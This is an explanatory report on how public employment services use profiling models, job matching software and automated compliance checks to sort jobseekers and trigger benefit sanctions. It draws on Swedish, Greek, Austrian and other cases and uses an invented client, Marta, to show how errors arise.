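# Automated profiling, job matching and benefit sanctions in public employment services

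## How employment services sort, match and check jobseekers

A public employment service is the state body that registers unemployed people, helps them find work and often checks whether they meet the conditions of their benefit. Large European examples are Germany's Bundesagentur für Arbeit, France Travail (formerly Pôle emploi) and Sweden's Arbetsförmedlingen. Some employment services pay the benefit themselves, but in Sweden, Spain and Belgium a separate body pays unemployment insurance, and the employment service reports suspected breaches to that body. A person who registers is called a client or jobseeker and deals with a caseworker, who may work for the agency or for a contractor.

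### Benefit conditions and sanctions

Countries usually set similar conditions. Clients must register, attend meetings, look for work and report on their search, apply for vacancies the agency selects, and accept suitable work. Sweden's current rules took effect in October 2025. Clients there must keep in contact with the employment service, help draw up an action plan and submit an activity report by the 14th of each month, according to *Basic requirement*, a page from the Swedish unemployment insurance fund Akademikernas a-kassa. Danish clients must also have an approved CV within two weeks of registering.

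Basic requirements of this sort are as old as unemployment benefit, but *The impact of monitoring and sanctioning on unemployment exit and job-finding rates* reports that most rich countries began to monitor job search and punish lapses only in the mid-1990s. The stated aim is to get people back to work sooner and reduce demand on the benefit system. The OECD's *How strict are activation requirements for unemployment and minimum income benefit recipients* warns that overly strict conditions can put off people who most need the money and help.

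The requirement to accept suitable work leaves the most to judgement. *Fungerar Arbetsförmedlingens kontroll av aktivitetsrapporter?* (2021), a report by Sweden's unemployment insurance inspectorate (IAF), sets out the national rules. The agency must take reasonable account of the client's qualifications and personal circumstances. A doctor's certificate can rule out a job, and family reasons can temporarily narrow the search area. The longer clients are unemployed, the wider the range of occupations and locations they must consider. The law did not specify how many applications make an active search, and its preparatory documents called for an overall assessment of the person's situation. One appeal court found that three applications in a month were too few, and another found that five in two months were too few.

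Discretion is an official's legal power to weigh circumstances like these before deciding. A fixed rule, such as the deadline on the 14th, gives the same result whenever its stated conditions hold. "Actively seeking suitable work" becomes a fixed rule only when somebody attaches a number to it. The Swedish agency began doing this in 2020, giving each client an individual range of applications to make each month, typically 6 to 20.

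A client who breaks a condition risks a sanction: a warning, or the suspension, reduction or cancellation of benefit. In IGAS's *Resources of and sanctions by PES*, inspectors for the French government compared six European services. Missing a meeting was a ground for sanction in all six. The penalties differed a good deal, as the rules stood in 2021–23:

| Service and benefit | Form of sanction | Range |
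|---|---|---|
| Germany, unemployment insurance | Suspension | 1 to 12 weeks |
| Germany, minimum income | Cut in the monthly payment | Steps of 10%, up to 30% |
| Flanders | Suspension | 4 to 52 weeks |
| France | Removal from the register, which stops benefit | 1 to 12 months |
| Sweden | Suspension | 1 to 45 days, then loss of entitlement |
| Denmark | Deduction for each day | €26.89 to €107.54 until the client visits the Jobcenter |

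France has since replaced its scheme with graduated sanctions, under a decree of 30 May 2025.

It is harder to establish how often agencies use these powers. IGAS divided the number of sanctions in 2021 by the average number of clients who could have received one, and got 46.3% for Denmark, 28.1% for Germany, 13.9% for Flanders and 11.3% for France. These ratios overstate the share of clients sanctioned, because one client can receive several sanctions in a year and far more people pass through a register than are on it in an average month. For Danes on unemployment insurance, the ratio is about 35%, but Denmark's own statistics put the share of clients with a sanction at 12.1%. In Germany, most suspensions of unemployment insurance lasted a week, and the main reason was late registration, which takes little judgement to detect.

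### Profiling, matching and compliance checking

Agencies use software for three tasks. Profiling sorts clients into groups by their estimated chance of finding work or their need for help. Matching selects or ranks vacancies for a client, or clients for a vacancy. Compliance checking compares what a client has done with what the benefit conditions require. The three often share a database, and a client may see them as one system, but they work differently.

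The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* describes three kinds of profiling: a caseworker's judgement alone, a rule-based tool that applies set criteria, and a statistical model. Greece's employment service uses a rule-based tool that sorts clients into five categories with a questionnaire of about 30 questions. Many agencies combine two of the three methods by letting caseworkers adjust the result.

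Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, explain how statistical profiling works. Developers use records of past clients, including how long each stayed unemployed, to estimate how education, work history, age and other characteristics relate to that outcome. They then use these estimates to predict the outcome for new clients. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, is the most common choice. Some agencies have moved to machine learning, which can detect more complicated patterns but makes it harder to see why a client got a particular score.

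The Flemish service, VDAB, uses a machine-learning model with more than 400 characteristics to estimate each client's chance of finding work within six months. Clients below 35% go into a red group, those at 65% or above go into a green group, and those in between go into orange and yellow groups. Clients with too little data for a score go into a black group. Caseworkers contact the red and black groups first and the others as capacity allows. People at the agency chose the cut-offs and decided what follows from each colour.

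An agency can know who is likely to stay unemployed without knowing what would help them. Körtner and Bonoli use the term "targeting" for the separate task of predicting which programme would help a given client most. Canada, the United States and Switzerland each built targeting systems and dropped them. The Canadian models often recommended the same programme for most clients.

Employment services have traditionally matched jobseekers to vacancies using a few fixed criteria, such as education and previous experience. When the OECD surveyed 41 services in spring 2023, about one in five was using AI to improve matching, and about one in six had an AI-based profiling tool.

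Compliance checking still relies mostly on fixed rules. IGAS uses the term "AI" for the administration of sanctions and distinguishes software that flags a breach for an adviser from software that issues the sanction, whether or not a person reviews it later. It places Denmark and Sweden at the highly automated end. But the Swedish check of monthly reports, as IAF describes it, used a short list of simple conditions, which were that the jobseeker had made enough applications, completed compulsory activities and left the free-text box empty. Reports that met every condition counted as reviewed, except for a random sample that went to staff along with all the reports that failed a condition.

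The Swedish insurance fund HRAK explains in *Dina rättigheter* that its system contacts the client when the employment service reports that an activity report did not arrive on time. Where relevant, the system also automatically decides to withhold days of benefit, though a caseworker takes the final decision. The fund states that it uses no profiling in this process, so a client can lose money through an automated process that involves no prediction.

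### From occupation code to referral

Matching takes four steps: coding, filtering, ranking, and then either suggesting a vacancy or ordering the jobseeker to apply. The following example shows what can go wrong in this process. Marta, the client, and her agency are both invented, though the agency combines features of several real ones.

Marta first registered nine years ago as a nursing assistant. Later she injured her back, retrained, and spent four years as a payroll clerk until her employer closed. When she registers again online, the system reopens her old profile. A profiling model gives her a 70% chance of finding work within six months, so the agency places her in the group that needs least help. As in Greece, her agency gives the clients judged most job-ready an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions, so no counsellor meets her and her profile still lists her as a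 nursing assistant.

**Coding** turns CVs and job advertisements into entries from a standard list of occupations and skills, so that software can compare them. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching* (Broecke, 2023) describes tools that do part of this work. A French tool suggests skills that a client's job history implies but the CV leaves out, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each suggestion after an interview. A similar tool in Flanders adds a lorry licence to the profile of anyone who has worked as a lorry driver. Another Flemish tool compares an advertisement with each of 600 occupations and proposes the closest. These tools can fill gaps in a profile, but the problem with Marta's is a complete and plausible entry for an occupation she left years ago. A caseworker who asked about her last job could have replaced the code in a few minutes.

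Sweden has a formal version of that correction. The agency's software proposes a "focus occupation" for many new clients, based on their experience, their education and the state of the labour market. A caseworker who thinks the proposal is wrong can replace it but must give a reason. However, the control officers whom IAF interviewed did not use the focus occupation when they judged whether a client had applied for suitable jobs. They looked instead at the action plan and the occupation codes and qualifications on file. An old code used in matching can therefore also be used in the check.

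The next step applies **hard filters**, yes-or-no tests that remove any vacancy that fails one, however well it fits otherwise. Marta's agency keeps only vacancies that are within 40 kilometres, match the hours she entered, require a qualification she holds and belong to her occupational group. A night job in a care home passes all four tests because her nursing certificate is still valid. Payroll jobs are removed because they belong to a different occupational group. An official with discretion could lift a filter to include a job 45 kilometres away that allows home working, or to search two occupational groups at once. But the official would need to know that the filter had removed something, which the list of results does not show.

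**Ranking** puts the remaining vacancies in order. The simplest version scores each vacancy by the share of its advertised skills that appear in the client's profile. The care home wants five skills and Marta's old profile contains all five, so it scores 1. A payroll advertisement also lists five skills, but her profile shows only one of them, so it would have scored 0.2 if it had reached this stage. The arithmetic is correct, but the profile is out of date, and a current one would reverse the order.

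More advanced systems use more information in their rankings. VDAB has used a deep-learning model that estimates the probability of a match from associations between keywords in client profiles and vacancies. Other tools learn from what clients click on, or from the clicks of people with similar profiles, as Korea's employment service does. Click data might have helped Marta, who has spent every evening looking at payroll jobs, but her agency's occupational filter removes those jobs before the ranking stage.

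How the agency uses the top of the list matters more than how it ranks the vacancies. If the care-home job were a **suggestion**, it would take Marta ten seconds to dismiss. If it is a **referral**, a vacancy that the agency directs her to, she must apply or face a penalty. Her agency sends out the highest-ranked vacancy as a referral, with ten days to apply. If a caseworker had read the vacancy first, they could have asked whether night shifts spent lifting patients were suitable for her. Under rules like Sweden's, a medical certificate would probably have settled the question.

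### From referral to suspension

Marta applies anyway, because she does not want trouble. On the ninth day she fills in the care home's form and gets a confirmation e-mail. While she is uploading the e-mail to the agency's portal, the connection drops, and she closes the page without noticing. After ten days the entry for this vacancy is "no application". Swedish clients run a comparable risk with their monthly reports. Akademikernas a-kassa's *Submit an activity report to Arbetsförmedlingen every month* tells them to click through to the confirmation, because they may lose benefit if the report is not submitted on time.

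An entry like Marta's can mean that a client did nothing or that a file never arrived. A phone call to her or to the care home would have shown which was true, but her agency's rule does not provide for one. If the file shows no application within ten days, the software automatically withdraws fourteen days of benefit overnight. An official with discretion could still have accepted the e-mail as proof afterwards, found the referral unsuitable, or given a warning.

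Employment services involve staff at different points in this sequence. In Sweden, clients who had not applied for a job the agency told them to apply for went to manual review, according to the agency's own account in WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022). So did anyone who wrote in the free-text box, though control officers told IAF that the text seldom changed their view of whether the person had been looking for work. France leaves more to judgement. Specialised advisers there assess a client's job search from a set of indications taken together, including reports from the client's caseworkers, according to Vie publique, the government's information site.

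A Swedish case from 2016 resembles Marta's. The parliamentary ombudsman (JO) described it the following year in *Arbetsförmedlingen kritiseras för att bl.a. ha dröjt med att besvara en fråga*. A woman on an employment programme had protected personal details and could not use the electronic login. In June she asked her caseworker how she should report, but got no answer until 30 August. Her reports for May and June never came in. She handed in a handwritten report for July on time, on 12 August, but her caseworker was on holiday and nobody registered it. The system automatically notifies the sanctions unit when it has no report by the 14th. The unit opened a case and made a preliminary decision to suspend her benefit for 45 days. It sent its letters to an old address, and nobody at the unit acted when several came back.

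The caseworker registered the July report on 29 August, and the unit dropped the 45-day suspension but kept the shorter ones for May and June. The local office had told the unit that it should disregard the missing reports because the agency was at fault. The unit replied, in effect, that participants are responsible for knowing the rules. The ombudsman criticised the agency and thought its late answer had probably contributed to the June suspension.

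### Three sources of harm

The two outcomes in that case had different causes. The July record was wrong, and correcting it ended the matter. The June record correctly showed that there was no report. The client was harmed by a strict rule, correctly applied after the agency had left her without an answer. Better data would not have helped her. Either the rule had to allow for a good reason, or the unit had to be willing to find one.

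A wrong prediction is a third source of harm, easily confused with the other two. Marta's 70% may have been a good estimate even if she is still looking for work after six months, as about three in ten clients with that score will be. In that case the model has failed to flag a person who needed help, which is called a false negative. A false positive is a client whom the model flags wrongly. One case cannot show whether a model is any good, so testing has to compare predictions with outcomes for many clients. A client like Marta usually gets help late or not at all. She also had no meeting at which someone might have noticed the old code.

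These problems need different remedies. An agency can re-estimate a model or move its cut-offs without correcting Marta's file, which lists her as a nursing assistant. Correcting files and repairing the portal will not stop clients from losing benefit when they report one day late. A legislature can reduce that penalty, but this will not make any prediction more accurate. Much public argument about "the algorithm" in employment services conflates these problems and tends to focus on prediction, perhaps because it is the newest part. Marta lost fourteen days of benefit because of a dropped connection and a rule that a clerk could have applied using paper records.

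### Why agencies automate

Agencies give fairly consistent reasons for wanting the software, and the first is a shortage of staff. In Greece the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, and French advisers had 350 to 400 each, according to IGAS figures. France Travail's workload then grew because, since January 2025, everyone on the French minimum income has had to register with it. JILPT (2025), a study from Japan's labour policy institute, reports that France Travail fears a staff shortage and is looking to AI to fill the gap. The agency says AI would support its advisers by taking over simple, repetitive work, leaving them more time for clients.

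In 2021, Sweden's employment agency received about 354,000 activity reports a month. It had 14 days to review each one, and a review took five minutes on average. The agency estimated that checking every report by hand would have needed 163 full-time staff in 2020, compared with 116 with automatic sorting. Even with automatic sorting, staff still reviewed many reports by hand. Among reports from people who could claim unemployment benefit in December 2020, IAF counted 95,528 that staff had reviewed by hand and 56,845 that the software had passed.

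Speed is another reason. The median time between a client sending a report and the agency reviewing it fell from 23 days in July 2020 to 6 days in March 2021. The software does not account for the whole drop. The automatic check had already covered every report since September 2019, while specialist control units took over the manual reviews only in March 2020, just as the pandemic interrupted reporting for several months.

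The agencies also appeal to equal treatment. Sweden moved its checks into those central units to make decisions more uniform, legally secure and efficient, according to IAF's *Kontrollarbetets utveckling i en arbetsförmedling i förändring* (2022). The argument has force because when caseworkers use their discretion differently, clients with the same record get different results and may never learn why. A fixed rule removes that kind of luck, but it also treats a client who never applied the same as one whose upload failed, because their files look the same. Uniform criteria do not guarantee even results either. From July 2020 to March 2021, the Swedish software sent a larger share of women's reports than of men's to manual review, and IAF did not analyse why.

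## Surveys and agency reports: how the systems are introduced

The most recent count of AI in European employment services comes from a questionnaire that the services filled in between April and June 2025. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in PES*, analysed the answers for the European Network of Public Employment Services, which covers the agencies of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Thirty-two of its 33 members took part. Belgium counts three times because Brussels, Wallonia and Flanders each run their own service.

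### What the surveys count

Nineteen of the 32 services, or 59%, said they use AI. The question covered new digital tools that the service had developed or implemented in the past two years, and the answers varied widely. Austria named a careers chatbot, Spain a virtual-reality program for practising job interviews, and Germany tests of software that recognises documents. Flanders named tools that include its prediction of who will find work. The total counts a service with a chatbot the same as one that uses a model to decide which clients a caseworker calls first.

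The total also misses some systems. Ireland is not among the 19, although it uses a statistical model to estimate each client's chance of leaving unemployment within 12 months. The score helps determine how much support the client gets and when. Slovenia and Slovakia are also left out, though both reported AI chatbots in answer to another question. Greece is counted, but its profiling tool is still a questionnaire with fixed rules.

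The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of the same survey, gives a higher figure, 63%, for the share of services using AI "for profiling or matching". This contradicts the full report, which puts the share using AI for any purpose at 59%.

All 32 services said they profile clients in some way, whether through interviews, software or both. Only Estonia described the process as entirely digital, while Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden called theirs mostly digital. Eighteen services mix digital and in-person steps, six work mostly in person, and four (Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Romania) work entirely in person. In Norway, a computer suggests a category and a counsellor has to approve it. Matching jobseekers to vacancies is somewhat more digital, with ten services doing it entirely or mostly digitally and four entirely or mostly in person.

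The survey's figure of 97% for the use of profiling tools, up from 61% in 2023, covers only the Youth Guarantee, the EU scheme that promises people under 30 a job, training place or further education within four months. Thirty of the 31 services that answered this part said they were "involved" in using profiling tools to tailor young people's action plans, and 16 of the 30 share the responsibility with other organisations. The 30 include all four services that profile entirely in person. The 2023 figure came from 28 services, so part of the rise may reflect differences in which services answered.

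The OECD survey of spring 2023 was broader, covering 41 services in 39 countries. It counted a service as a user if it had at least one tool for a given function. By that measure, 78% had a profiling tool and at least 78% had a matching tool. Only 34% had a tool for choosing a suitable programme for a client. The World Bank's *AI in public employment services*, an article about its work in Greece, says that "virtually all" agencies use profiling models. The discrepancy is probably due to different definitions of a model.

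Counting individual tools makes adoption look much more concentrated. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, studied 11 European services. In late 2023 they had 34 AI or advanced-analytics projects, of which 22 were in routine use. Sweden, France and Flanders accounted for 17 of those 22. The other eight services had five between them, although Pieterson had chosen all 11 for their AI plans or experience.

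Staffing changes are consistent with the motive that agencies usually give. Between 2023 and 2025, 20 of the 32 European services lost staff and 12 gained, though Italy, one of the 12, supplied no staff numbers. Three quarters named limited human resources as a challenge. Comparing the published lists of countries suggests a link between staff losses and AI use. Of the 19 services that reported using AI, 14 had lost staff, compared with 6 of the other 13. With so few services, this difference could be due to chance, and the lists do not show whether the staff losses or the AI came first. Staff may also have left for reasons unrelated to software, such as budget cuts or the end of a project.

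Agencies answered all these questions about themselves. Counting tools does not measure how often they are wrong, and clients whom a tool put in the wrong group cannot appear in the results.

### A profiling model for Greece

Greece's employment service, DYPA, has let the World Bank and the OECD work with its records, so the early stages of introducing a system are easier to follow there than in most countries. The Jobs Again Act of April 2022 began a reform of the agency's organisation and processes, and EU recovery money helped pay for the digital part. The World Bank then developed a machine-learning profiling model for DYPA, with separate EU funding. The model's stated purpose was to ration scarce help. Over half of Greek jobseekers never meet a counsellor, and a meeting may last less than 15 minutes.

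The tool it was meant to replace dates from November 2018. DYPA uses it to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 85 puts the client in category 1, "job-ready", and lower bands lead to categories 2, 3 and 4. Some facts override the score. For example, homeless people and former prisoners who face serious barriers go into category 5. A counsellor then has to confirm or change the category in a meeting. About 48% of jobseekers receive a suggested category, and 35% receive a confirmed one.

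The OECD's *Proposal for a Digital Tool to Identify Vulnerable Clients Needing Intensive Support* compared these categories with what happened to people who registered between November 2018 and the end of 2023:

| DYPA category | Share of all jobseekers | Found work within 12 months | Left the register for administrative reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (job-ready) | 3% | 67% | 13% |
| 2 | 6% | 60% | 15% |
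| 3 | 17% | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 (major barriers) | 2% | 25% | 49% |
| No category | 66% | 66% | 32% |

The categories rank people's chances of finding work correctly, but only roughly. A third of the job-ready clients, who get no counselling sessions, had not found work within a year, and a quarter of those in category 5 had found work. Two thirds of jobseekers had no category, and they found work about as often as the job-ready. Many of them may be seasonal workers who register again every year.

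The model had to draw on DYPA's registration records and on ERGANI, a separate register of employment contracts. Schnitzer and Honorati (2025), in *Data and AI solutions for Public Employment Services*, report that the databases were rich but poorly documented, and that technical and operational staff had to work closely together to extract, interpret and connect them. This work also let DYPA answer basic questions, such as how long a jobseeker waits for an action plan.

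The OECD linked the same two sources for its own analysis, which covered 15.2 million periods of unemployment and about 3.07 million people. ERGANI leaves out public servants and the self-employed, so a client who opened a shop looks the same as one who found no work. DYPA has education data for 91% of ordinary jobseekers but only 53% of those in "special groups", a legal category that includes refugees, Roma and homeless people. A model therefore has less information about some of the people it is meant to identify.

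**Target.** Developers also have to choose what the model predicts. Descriptions of the Greek target vary. The World Bank's article refers to unemployment duration, Schnitzer and Honorati to "distance from the labor market", and the OECD to the likelihood of long-term unemployment. The choice can change which jobseekers appear to be at higher risk. In DYPA's figures, 19% of former prisoners' registrations last more than 12 months, compared with 24% for jobseekers outside the vulnerable and special groups, so former prisoners are the lower risk when judged by time on the register. But only 19% of their registrations lead to a job within 12 months, compared with 42% for the other jobseekers.

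Among former prisoners, 75% of registrations end for administrative reasons, which include failing to renew a registration card and other kinds of non-compliance. A model trained on time spent on the register would count these people as successes, while one trained on entry into work would put them among the clients who most need help. Ireland's model already predicts moves into employment, but an agency can do this only if it can link its records to employment data.

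**Building or buying.** DYPA had outside specialists build a model around its own data. Its staff asked for features that machine learning could not deliver with the data available, and the specialists proposed models that were technically sound but did not fully meet the agency's needs. Buying a finished product caused other problems in Ukraine, where employment offices in two regions used licences for SkillLab, a private platform that profiles skills and writes CVs. Schnitzer and Honorati list three: connecting the platform to the agency's information system, incomplete data on training courses, and a mismatch between European and national lists of skills.

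The World Bank calls the Greek model "effective" and says it captures complex patterns that traditional models miss. Neither of its accounts supports this with figures, such as an accuracy rate, counts of false positives and false negatives, or a comparison with the old questionnaire on the same clients. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model would have moved many people out of the wrong category or only a few.

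Estonia gives an accuracy figure for its tool, OTT, which uses about 60 variables to predict whether clients will find work and whether they will return to unemployment. According to the OECD, 95% of its predictions are correct. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each outcome is. If 95 out of 100 clients stay in work, a program that predicted this for everybody would be right 95% of the time but would identify nobody who needed help.

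The builders of the Greek model named three main hurdles: legal and ethical problems such as discrimination and privacy, the quality of the data, and the fit between the model and the agency's work. They also expected some resistance from staff and clients and wanted continuous monitoring, but they reported no test for discrimination. Discrimination is a practical concern in Greece because the OECD's separate analysis found age, marital status and gender among the more important predictors of long-term unemployment there. Critics of Austria's profiling model objected to its use of similar variables.

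### From pilot to routine use

DYPA had the World Bank's proposal for a new profiling model in 2024 but had still not decided whether to adopt it when the OECD wrote its own proposal. The OECD therefore designed a counsellor's dashboard that would work with either the old profiling tool or the new one. The dashboard would flag clients at registration, suggest a meeting time, and list the factors that lower each person's chances of finding work. The OECD also pointed out that DYPA could improve its profiling more cheaply by keeping its questionnaire and adding each client's earlier periods of unemployment. These are strong predictors, and DYPA already has them in its system.

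Only about 4.5% of Greek jobseekers take part in DYPA's job programmes or group counselling. After adjusting for age, sex, education, region and year, the OECD estimated that clients in categories 2 and 3 had an 11% chance of taking part, compared with 8% in category 4 and 4% in category 5. The people the current tool identifies as furthest from work are therefore among the least likely to get this kind of support. Some may be unwilling or unable to take part, and the data cannot distinguish this from the agency's own choices. In either case, more accurate profiling would not by itself get these people more support.

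The usual next step is a pilot, and published pilots tend to be small. In Poland, the regional labour office in Pomerania tried a machine-learning tool, separate from the country's earlier national profiling system, that suggests occupations to jobseekers based on the tasks in their last three jobs. Counsellors and clients were satisfied, and the tool suggested options they had not thought of. However, it lacked information on education, skills and preferences, so some suggestions did not suit the person. Schnitzer and Honorati describe these results as qualitative. They also report a design for a randomised trial in Ukraine that would use administrative records of employment and income, which could show whether clients found more work.

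Caseworkers then have to learn what a score means and when to overrule it. The published accounts contain little about this stage. The World Bank asks for "capacity building" without describing a course. DYPA already runs a 35-hour course for counsellors, which 93 of them took in 2023, but it is about supporting vulnerable clients. The OECD wants either a counsellor to review the order in which the software schedules first meetings or clients to be able to opt out. DYPA's counsellors are short of time, which would make the review less useful.

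The Dutch employment service, UWV, developed its Work Profiler between 2007 and 2010, starting with 550 possible items and cutting them to 20. It introduced the tool in some regions in 2011 and across the country in 2015. More recently, it revised the model and added predictors such as household information. Revision is necessary because the link between a client's characteristics and the chance of work can change with the labour market. The Flemish service, VDAB, used clients' clicks on its website in a prototype of its profiling model but left them out of the final version because the data were incomplete.

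Agencies more often evaluate whether people like a tool or whether it saves time than whether clients do better. Pieterson found that employment services were concentrating on learning about AI, and that they based their reports of positive results on "soft" indicators. DYPA's video counselling has satisfaction ratings of 87% from jobseekers and 88% from employers. VDAB's AI-based careers test takes 10 minutes instead of 45. These are real benefits, particularly for a busy counsellor, but a client could be satisfied with a quick test and still receive poor advice. Schnitzer and Honorati, who favour the technology, call the evidence on AI in employment services "scant and mixed".

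### Germany, Latvia and South Korea

Germany's employment service has over 60,000 staff, far more than DYPA, and the number grew between 2023 and 2025. The AI projects it described in the European survey are for its own employees and cover document recognition and internal knowledge management. Counsellors there still draw up action plans with clients in person. Jalvingh and colleagues also cite Germany as a country where AI-assisted profiling or skills-based matching is in development or in use. These applications raise harder ethical questions than the internal projects.

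German authorities have tried to settle some of these questions in advance. In 2022 a network of labour and social security bodies, convened by the federal labour ministry, published voluntary guidelines for planning, developing and using AI. Such guidelines can bring lawyers, staff representatives and caseworkers into a project before the design is fixed, which might have helped the Greek team. But they are weak evidence about any particular system, because an agency can adopt good principles and still misjudge its clients.

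Latvia is at an earlier stage. Its service was not among the 19 that reported using AI, although its matching is mostly digital and its action plans are fully digital. The OECD worked with the service on a modernisation plan, published in 2024, that includes matching people by skills as well as by occupation. Skills matching could help jobseekers who learned a trade without getting a certificate, or whose foreign qualifications employers do not recognise. It could also have shown payroll jobs to Marta, the invented client in the previous section, though they would have ranked low on her list until somebody updated her profile. Keeping profiles up to date takes staff, and Latvia's service lost employees between 2023 and 2025, with turnover above 30%.

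Between 2018 and 2020, South Korea's employment service used AI to collect information from public job postings and build a current database of occupations and their requirements. It extended AI to job matching only afterwards. JobCare, a separate Korean tool for career counselling, uses a person's work history and qualifications, together with labour-market data, to suggest occupations and training. A bad suggestion from such a tool does not reduce anyone's benefits unless the agency makes following it compulsory.

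### Universal Jobmatch in Britain

Britain made a job-matching site compulsory for some claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions launched Universal Jobmatch in November 2012, and the recruitment company Monster ran it under contract. Anyone could search the site for vacancies, and it compared registered users' CVs with the jobs on offer. From 2013 an adviser could issue a formal direction requiring a person on Jobseeker's Allowance to create a profile and upload a CV. A claimant who refused without good reason risked losing the allowance for four weeks, or 13 weeks for a repeated failure.

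Advisers could see the applications and other activity recorded in a claimant's account only with the claimant's permission, and the department's guidance told them that they could not insist on it. Many claimants may not have known this. They still had to prove that they were looking for work, but they could do so in other ways, such as with a written record. That was a fine distinction for a claimant facing an official who could start a sanction, and it is not possible to tell from the formal rules alone how many people felt free to refuse.

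The site also carried fake and duplicate advertisements, which drew criticism from journalists and members of parliament for years. Claimants who were required to use it could end up sending their CVs to fraudsters. In May 2018, as Monster's contract was ending, the department replaced Universal Jobmatch with Find a job, a site run by the search company Adzuna. It did not transfer the old accounts, so users had until the middle of June to save their CVs and application histories, which for some of them were also their evidence of having looked for work.

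Universal Jobmatch appears in neither survey. Britain did not answer the OECD's questionnaire and does not belong to the European network, and the site had closed years before either survey took place. Abandoned systems in countries that did take part are nearly as hard to find, because agencies asked about tools developed in the past two years have no reason to mention one they have switched off.

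## Tests and audits on agency records: who is misjudged or filtered out

An agency's records can show how often a profiling model is wrong, which surveys cannot. The records contain what the agency knew about each client at registration and what happened to that client later. Researchers can run a model on past clients, compare its predictions with the outcomes and count the mistakes separately for women and men, or for citizens and foreigners.

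### How a probability becomes a group

Before training a profiling model on past clients' records, developers set some of the records aside for testing. If the model is a logistic regression, training gives each characteristic a weight. The model then adds up the weights that apply to a client and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers compare the probabilities for clients in the set-aside records with those clients' actual outcomes. Testing on clients from a later year is more realistic, because the agency will use the model on future clients.

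Somebody has to choose a cut-off before an agency can sort clients by their predicted probability of staying unemployed. With a cut-off of 40%, the agency flags a client at 41% and passes over one at 39%, though their prospects are practically the same. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who will stay unemployed, but also more of those who will not.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 new clients, of whom 300 will become long-term unemployed. It sets the cut-off so that the model flags 300 people, and the model is right about 180 of them. The other 120 flags are false positives. The model also misses 120 people who do become long-term unemployed (the false negatives), and it correctly leaves 580 people unflagged. Four measures describe this result:

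- Accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all clients = (180 + 580) ÷ 1,000 = 76%
- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 180 ÷ 300 = 60%
- False positive rate = wrong flags ÷ everyone who does not become long-term unemployed = 120 ÷ 700 = 17%
- False negative rate = missed clients ÷ everyone who does become long-term unemployed = 120 ÷ 300 = 40%

Accuracy is the least useful of the four. A program that flagged nobody would be 70% accurate, and Estonia's figure of 95% has the same weakness. Precision can mislead too. If the model flagged only 100 people and was right about 60, its precision would still be 60%, but it would miss 240 of the 300 people it should have flagged. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from the EU-funded HECAT project, warns that many published accuracy figures do not show how often a model misses people at high risk.

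Now divide the same 1,000 clients into two groups of 500:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Become long-term unemployed | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 40 |
| Missed clients | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 80% |
| Precision | 64% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 300 = 27% | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |

The model is more accurate for group Y than for group X, but it fails to flag 60% of the people in group Y who are heading for long-term unemployment, compared with 30% in group X. If being flagged brings extra help, group Y is worse off, because a larger share of those who need the help do not get it.

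If a flag withholds help or brings extra checks, the disadvantage moves to group X. Among people who would have found work within the year, the model wrongly flags 27% in group X and 10% in group Y. Correct flags can also do harm. The 140 people in group X whom the model correctly flagged would lose help because of the flag, but they are not included in any error rate.

When long-term unemployment is more common in one group than in another, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter most, and that depends on how the agency treats the people the model flags.

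### Austria's AMAS

The Austrian employment service, AMS, designed a system that would reduce help for clients with very good or very bad scores. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, dates the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for employment programmes. A private company, Synthesis, built the system, known as AMAS. AMS piloted it in autumn 2018, but legal objections halted it before regular use began, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

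Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the model's design from eight documents, including Synthesis's technical papers and the agency's replies to oversight bodies. The inputs were gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care obligations, occupational group, the local labour market and the client's work history over the previous four years. Most were very coarse. Age had three bands, health impairment was yes or no, and every occupation counted as either "production" or "services". The model counted care obligations only for women. The head of AMS defended this by saying that, in the data, caring had little effect on men's chances of finding work.

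AMAS made two predictions for each client. The short-term model estimated the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term model the chance of at least 180 days within two years. Clients with a short-term chance above 66% went into group A. Those with a long-term chance below 25% went into group C, and everyone else into group B.

AMS planned to spend most of its money on group B. Group A would get fewer courses and subsidies because its members would probably find work anyway. AMS would refer group C to an outside organisation for cheaper support meant to stabilise people's circumstances and strengthen their motivation. Clients under 25 would keep full support whatever their score. AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the job chances of people in groups A and C. It could not test this with AMAS, which predicted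 only who would find work.

Synthesis made 96 separate models, with a short-term and a long-term version for each of four populations (people with a complete work history, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background" and young adults) at each of 12 points in a spell of unemployment.

Public criticism focused on gender. In the example model that Synthesis published in 2018, being female lowered the score by 0.14 on the scale used before conversion to a probability. This deduction could either increase or reduce the help a woman got. A man with a short-term chance of 67% would be in group A. A woman with an otherwise identical record would have a chance of about 64%, so she would be in group B and get more help than he would. But a similar deduction in the long-term model could move a woman from group B to group C, where she would get less. Women who had children or relatives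 to look after also received the care deduction.

AMS replied that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and that leaving out a client's disadvantages would make the predictions worse without removing the disadvantages. An agency does need to identify people who face discrimination if it wants to give them more help. But AMAS would have used the same information to decide who should get less help, and AMS itself told the equal treatment ombud that a high proportion of refugees fell into group C.

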